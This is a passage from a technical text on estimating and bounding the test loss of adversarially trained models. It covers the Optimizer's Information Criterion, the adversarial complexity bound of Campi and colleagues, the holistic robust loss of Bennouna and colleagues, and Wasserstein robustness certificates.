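The trace formula assumes that training minimises the same loss that we report. Iyengar and colleagues drop this assumption in their Optimizer's Information Criterion, which corrects the training loss as follows:

corrected loss = L_n(θ̂) − (1/n²) · [∇g(θ̂, z_1)·I(z_1) + … + ∇g(θ̂, z_n)·I(z_n)]

Here ∇g is the gradient of the reported loss, and the influence function I(z) measures how fast the fitted parameters move as the data distribution gives more weight to z. An example makes the correction larger when it moves the parameters in the direction that lowers its own loss.

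For example, if the fitted model is a sample mean and the loss is (z − θ)², the influence of z is z − μ and the gradient at μ is −2(z − μ), so the expected correction is about 2σ²/n. This matches the gap from the replace-one identity. For ERM in general, the influence is −H⁻¹∇g, and the correction reduces to the trace formula.

If training minimises a different loss from the one reported, the correction can be positive or negative. This would matter for TRADES, since researchers usually report a loss other than its training objective.

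In one example from Iyengar and colleagues, an investor uses 100 observations to choose a portfolio of 40 assets, guarding against all distributions within some distance of the sample. Choosing this distance by training loss always gives zero, because plain ERM has the lowest training loss by definition. Five-fold cross-validation overestimated the true cost, while the criterion followed it closely enough to find the best distance and required no further optimisation.

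However, the corrected loss is an estimate, not an upper bound. The correction removes the bias up to terms smaller than 1/n but leaves the sampling noise, so the corrected loss is still too low in roughly half of all samples. In the logistic regression with 10,000 examples, if the loss per example has a standard deviation of 1, the average loss has a standard error of 0.01, which is as large as the correction.

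### When the correction works under attack

Adversarial losses have kinks where the worst perturbation changes direction. Iyengar and colleagues show that some kinks are harmless as long as the expected loss is still smooth.

Suppose we estimate a number θ with loss (z − θ)², and an adversary can shift z by up to ε. The adversarial loss is

(|z − θ| + ε)²

The adversarial loss has a kink at θ = z, but averaging over normally distributed z smooths it out. If z has standard deviation 1 and ε = 0.5, the gradient has variance V = 8.19 and the expected loss has curvature H = 2.80. The gap between training and test loss is then about V/(Hn) = 2.93/n, compared with 2/n without an adversary.

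H is hard to estimate. Each example's loss has a second derivative of 2 everywhere except at its kink, so averaging over the sample gives 2 and misses the 0.80 that the kinks contribute. The estimated gap is then 4.10/n, which is 40% too high. The bias formula of Iyengar and colleagues covers this loss, but their simple estimate of H requires a smooth loss. When the loss has kinks, we also have to estimate how densely the data lie around them.

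Logistic regression under an ℓ∞ attack is a more useful case. The adversary lowers every margin by ε‖w‖₁, which is smooth as long as no weight is zero. The correction should therefore work if the best robust weights are all clearly different from zero. If training sets some of them to exactly zero, the second derivative does not exist at those weights.

A correction of order 1/n cannot always remove the gap between training and test loss. For a linear classifier with a linear loss, for example, the gap shrinks only like 1/√n when the radius equals μ.

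Deep networks violate nearly every assumption behind this correction. Their training loss has many minimisers, so H has no inverse, and the quadratic approximation requires far more examples than parameters. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters and 50,000 training images, the p/n rule would give a gap of 220, which is absurdly large for a cross-entropy loss.

### Counting the examples that shape the model

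*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) obtains an upper bound from the training set alone, for models whose training problem is convex. The main example is support vector regression, which predicts that a value will fall within a band around a linear function of the inputs. Training balances the width of the band against how far training points lie outside it.

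Under attack, each point has a region of possible perturbations, and the prediction is wrong if any part of that region lies outside the band. To make the band robust, training can include a finite number of perturbed copies of each point. The "adversarial complexity" is the number of training points that meet at least one of two conditions:

- Part of the point's region lies outside the band.
- One of the copies used in training lies exactly on the band's edge.

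The first condition counts training errors under attack. The second adds the points that hold the edge in place, and so corrects for overfitting.

A leave-one-out argument shows why this count limits the error on new data. Suppose we draw N + 1 points and fit the band to all of them. If a point meets neither condition, removing it leaves the band unchanged, because the problem is convex, so the band fitted to the other N points still contains that point's whole region. When we leave one point out and refit, the prediction for it can therefore be wrong only if it was counted. Since every point is equally likely to be the one left out, the expected error under attack after training on N points is at most the expected count for N + 1 points, divided by N + 1.

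The theorem of Campi and colleagues is stronger, because it applies to the fitted band itself and gives both a lower and an upper limit. The limits lie on either side of the count divided by N and approach it as N grows. They hold for any data distribution in which the output varies continuously, and for attacks stronger than those used in training.

In an artificial example with 500 points, ordinary training produced a band that contained every point, so the training error was zero. Seven points counted towards the ordinary complexity, however, so the error without an attack could be as high as 5.5%. Under attack, 24 regions lay partly outside the band, and the error was between 1.6% and 11%. Training with perturbed copies widened the band by 13% and halved the upper limit under attack to 5.5%. All these limits hold with 99.99% confidence.

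Campi and colleagues also applied the method to NASA flights in which a scale model of an airliner stalled. They trained on 1,350 points from 12 flights and tested on four others.

| Training | Half-width of the band | Adversarial complexity | Limits on error under attack | Error on the other flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.127 | 108 | 4.8% to 12.0% | 1.92% |
| With perturbed copies | 0.150 | 14 | 0.20% to 2.93% | 0.34% |

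The last column does not measure error under a worst-case attack. Campi and colleagues multiply it by four, treating the four new flights as four draws from each region, which gives 7.7% and 1.4%. Both figures are within the limits, but Campi and colleagues concede that the multiplication is crude, so this is only a weak check.

About 310 held-out points with no errors under attack would also give an upper limit of 2.93% with 99.99% confidence. The method is therefore most useful when a few hundred extra points are hard to obtain.

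The theorem does not extend to deep networks, because their training problem is not convex. Nearly every image probably affects the weights of a network trained to a low loss, so even if some version of the theorem held, the count of such images would be close to n and the upper bound close to 1.

### Reweighting the sample with a Kullback–Leibler ball

We can also replace the training loss with the highest expected loss over an ambiguity set, which is a set of distributions close to the sample. If the set contains the true distribution D, this worst case is at least the test loss. The set used in adversarial training contains only distributions made by moving the examples slightly, but sampling error mostly consists of having too many examples of one kind and too few of another. A better set would therefore include distributions that weight the examples differently.

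The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appeared in the PAC-Bayesian bound, is a natural way to limit those changes. Suppose a model fixed in advance has a true error rate q. The probability that its error rate on n examples is as low as p, for some p below q, is at most e^(−n·KL), where

KL = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The probability that the sample diverges from the true distribution by r therefore shrinks exponentially with rn. The worst-case error rate over all distributions within divergence r of the sample is below the true error rate with probability at most e^(−rn).

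For example, if the zero–one loss averages 0.30 and r = 0.01, the worst distribution within the ball raises the weight of each misclassified example by 22% and lowers the weight of the others by 10%. This raises the loss to 0.367, the value of q at which the divergence is 0.01. With 300 examples, e^(−rn) is 5%, so 0.367 is a 95% upper bound for a fixed model. With 10,000 examples, r can be as small as 0.0003, and the bound falls to 0.311, slightly tighter than Hoeffding's 0.312.

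For small r, the worst case is roughly the average loss plus √(2r · variance of the loss). The extra term is largest when a model does very well on some examples and very badly on others.

A model trained on the sample needs a much larger r than one fixed in advance. The invented image classifier had an adversarial training loss of 0.20 and a test loss of 0.50. With r = 0.01, its worst-case loss is only 0.26, and reaching 0.50 takes r = 0.19. If the training error is zero, reweighting the sample leaves it at zero. The ball then has to include distributions that put some weight on an example outside the sample, and the worst-case error is 1 − e^(−r). Covering the 53% test error of the network trained by Schmidt and colleagues would take r = 0.76.

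### The holistic robust loss

Bennouna and colleagues combine this ball with adversarial perturbations in what they call the holistic robust (HR) loss. It is the highest expected loss after three kinds of change to the sample, each with its own parameter:

- **N** is the set of allowed perturbations, such as all changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. Every example may move within it.
- **α** is the share of examples that may change completely. It covers poisoning, where someone corrupts part of the training data, for instance by switching labels.
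- **r** limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the altered sample and the final distribution. It covers sampling error.

When α = 0 and r = 0, the HR loss is the ordinary adversarial training loss. In general, it is a weighted average of the same adversarial losses, with more weight on the higher ones, plus some weight on the largest loss any possible example could have.

The certificate guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−rn + O(1)), the HR loss is at least the test loss under attack for every setting of the parameters. It therefore holds for whichever parameters training selects and does not depend on how many there are. Bennouna and colleagues also prove a form of tightness. For any loss that is lower than the HR loss on even one sample, there is a distribution and an adversary for which the probability that it fails as an upper bound shrinks more slowly than e^(−rn).

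### What the certificate requires

The O(1) term does not depend on n but can be very large. It equals m·ln(4/δ), where δ is a safety margin and m is the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover all possible examples. The set N must extend at least δ beyond the actual attack, and α must exceed the share of poisoned data by at least δ.

The bound is loose even in a very simple case. Suppose the input is a single number between 0 and 1 and there are two labels. With δ = 0.1, it takes five balls to cover the inputs for each label, so m = 10 and the constant is 37. For 95% confidence with 10,000 examples, r must be at least 0.004. Even if no data are poisoned, α must be 0.1. If the average zero–one loss is 0.30, α raises the bound to 0.40 and r raises it further to 0.44. We also have to measure the 0.30 at a radius 0.1 larger than that of the actual attack. The best choice of δ lowers the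 bound only to about 0.42, still far above the 0.312 that 10,000 held-out examples would give.

The certificate depends on the size of the input space rather than the number of network parameters, which makes its constant far too large to be useful for images. A colour image in CIFAR-10 has 3,072 pixel values, and covering all possible images takes 2^3072 balls, or about 10^925, even if each ball extends a quarter of the brightness range on either side of its centre. Photographs fill only a small part of this space, but nobody knows how many balls they would need.

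The certificate also requires a bounded loss, but cross-entropy is unbounded. The largest possible loss matters even when the training loss is zero. If that maximum is 19.1, the highest test loss in the 100-image run that Hayes described, then r = 0.01 can add as much as 0.19.

### Training with the HR loss

Computing the exact HR loss of a network would require the worst perturbation of every training image and the worst possible example overall. Bennouna and colleagues approximate both in each batch:

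1. Perturb every image in the batch with PGD and record its loss.
2. Solve a small convex problem for the weights that maximise the HR loss of the batch, using the highest loss in the batch in place of the highest possible loss.
3. Update the network with the weighted average of the gradients.

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised the training time from 2.60 to 2.75 minutes per epoch. The extra time depends on the batch size, not the network, so it matters more for small networks. A small network for handwritten digits took over four times as long to train as with plain adversarial training.

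Each approximation makes the computed loss too low. PGD may miss the worst perturbation, the highest loss in a batch is usually below the highest possible loss, and splitting the data into batches also lowers the result. Suppose two batches of equal size have error rates of 0 and 0.60. With r = 0.01, their approximate worst cases are 0 and 0.668, which average 0.334, but the worst case for both batches together is 0.367. The reported loss is therefore not the one in the certificate. A proper check would at least recompute the HR loss over the whole training set with the final weights.

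Bennouna and colleagues repeated Rice and colleagues' experiment on robust overfitting, using a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ten-step PGD at a radius of 8/255. The table gives test errors under attack, in per cent.

| Method | End of training | Lowest during training | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with early stopping | 46.9 | 46.7 | 0.2 |
| Plain PGD | 53.9 | 46.8 | 7.1 |
| TRADES | 52.0 | 48.8 | 3.2 |
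| HR | 49.6 | 47.8 | 1.8 |

The published table also has rows for the ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties that Rice and colleagues tested, but it swaps the two penalties' lowest errors. The printed errors would make both rises 6.6, whereas the table gives 4.4 and 8.8, which match the original figures. The published rise for plain PGD is 7.2, although the rounded figures differ by 7.1.

HR training removes about three quarters of the late rise in error, and its test loss falls throughout training. But its final error is 2.7 points higher than plain PGD with early stopping, and its best checkpoint is one point worse than plain PGD's best. Bennouna and colleagues reply that early stopping may be unreliable because the test error changes quickly around its lowest point. That may be true for small datasets, but on CIFAR-10 a small validation set was enough to choose when to stop.

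HR training puts more weight on examples with a high loss, while Liu and colleagues reduced robust overfitting by giving hard examples less weight. The two results together show that the amount of weight on hard examples can't by itself determine whether a network overfits.

HR training did better when the data had several problems at once. In one experiment, Bennouna and colleagues trained on a quarter of CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels switched, and tested on images attacked with an ℓ2 radius of 0.1. The average test error over ten trials was 36.6% for HR, 40.6% for plain adversarial training and 52.2% for ordinary training. With correct labels, the advantage over plain adversarial training was only 0.8 points. Some advantage was to be expected, because they used validation data to choose among 64 parameter settings for HR, including all four available to plain adversarial training.

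In the experiment with switched labels, the HR training loss was usually above the test loss, which was not true of the other methods. This is encouraging, but it is partly due to the wrong labels, which raise the training loss of any network that doesn't memorise them, while the test labels are all correct. The experiment on robust overfitting had no wrong labels, but the theorem doesn't cover it because it used α = 0 and the same radius in training and testing, which left no safety margin.

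One can report a worst-case loss without training on it. Gotoh and colleagues point out that training against the worst case doesn't guarantee a better expected result on new data than plain ERM, so a model can be worse than the ERM solution even if its worst-case loss reliably exceeds its test loss. They prove that, for samples of moderate size, one can generally do better than ERM if optimistic training, which assumes the best case within a set of distributions, is also an option. But the optimistic solutions are more sensitive to errors in the assumed distribution.

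### Wasserstein balls

A Wasserstein ball limits how far the examples can move on average. If its size reflects only the expected attack, it does not cover sampling error. Suppose a classifier always answers "yes", which is right for 80% of the sample but only 70% of the population. Its training error is 0.20 and its test error is 0.30. Moving the inputs doesn't change its answers, so if the labels are fixed, the worst-case error is 0.20 for a ball of any size. A Kullback–Leibler ball covers the difference once r reaches 0.026, but it doesn't protect against an attack because it does not move the examples.

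Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, therefore add a separate term for sampling error. They replace the fixed radius with a charge for each perturbation:

φ(θ, z) = the maximum of ℓ(θ, z′) − γ·c(z, z′) over all z′

Here c is the cost of moving z to z′, such as the squared distance, and γ is the price per unit of cost. For any average budget ρ, with high probability,

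worst-case test loss ≤ γρ + average of φ over the training sample + sampling term

Bennouna and colleagues object that Wasserstein methods ignore sampling error, which is true of the training objective but not of this guarantee. The method also has an advantage over PGD training when the loss is smooth and γ is large enough. The maximisation then has a single peak that gradient ascent reliably finds, so there is no doubt about whether the attack was strong enough. This condition held for 98% of the training images in the experiment on handwritten digits, but it excludes networks with the usual ReLU activations, which are not smooth, and covers only small perturbations.

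The weak point of the bound is its sampling term, which grows like √(p/n) for p parameters and n training examples. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, √(p/n) alone is about 15. Sinha and colleagues concede that the bound may be too large for practical use in security, and they leave the sampling term out when they plot their certificate. The plotted curve still lay above the worst-case test loss on handwritten digits, but the omission matters less for digits because networks overfit far less on them than on photographs.

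A Wasserstein ball can also be large enough to cover both the attack and sampling error. Selvi and colleagues combine both protections for logistic regression, where the training problem stays convex. This is much harder for image classifiers, because the Wasserstein distance between a sample of n points and its distribution shrinks only like n^(−1/d) when the data fill d dimensions.

Evaluating φ on held-out data avoids the large sampling term. Sinha and colleagues suggest doing this to check how sensitive a trained model is. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, so does φ, and Hoeffding's inequality applies. With γ chosen in advance and 10,000 held-out examples, the worst-case test loss is at most γρ plus the held-out average of φ plus 0.012, with 95% confidence. Setting ρ = ε² covers every attack that moves each example by at most ε in Euclidean distance.
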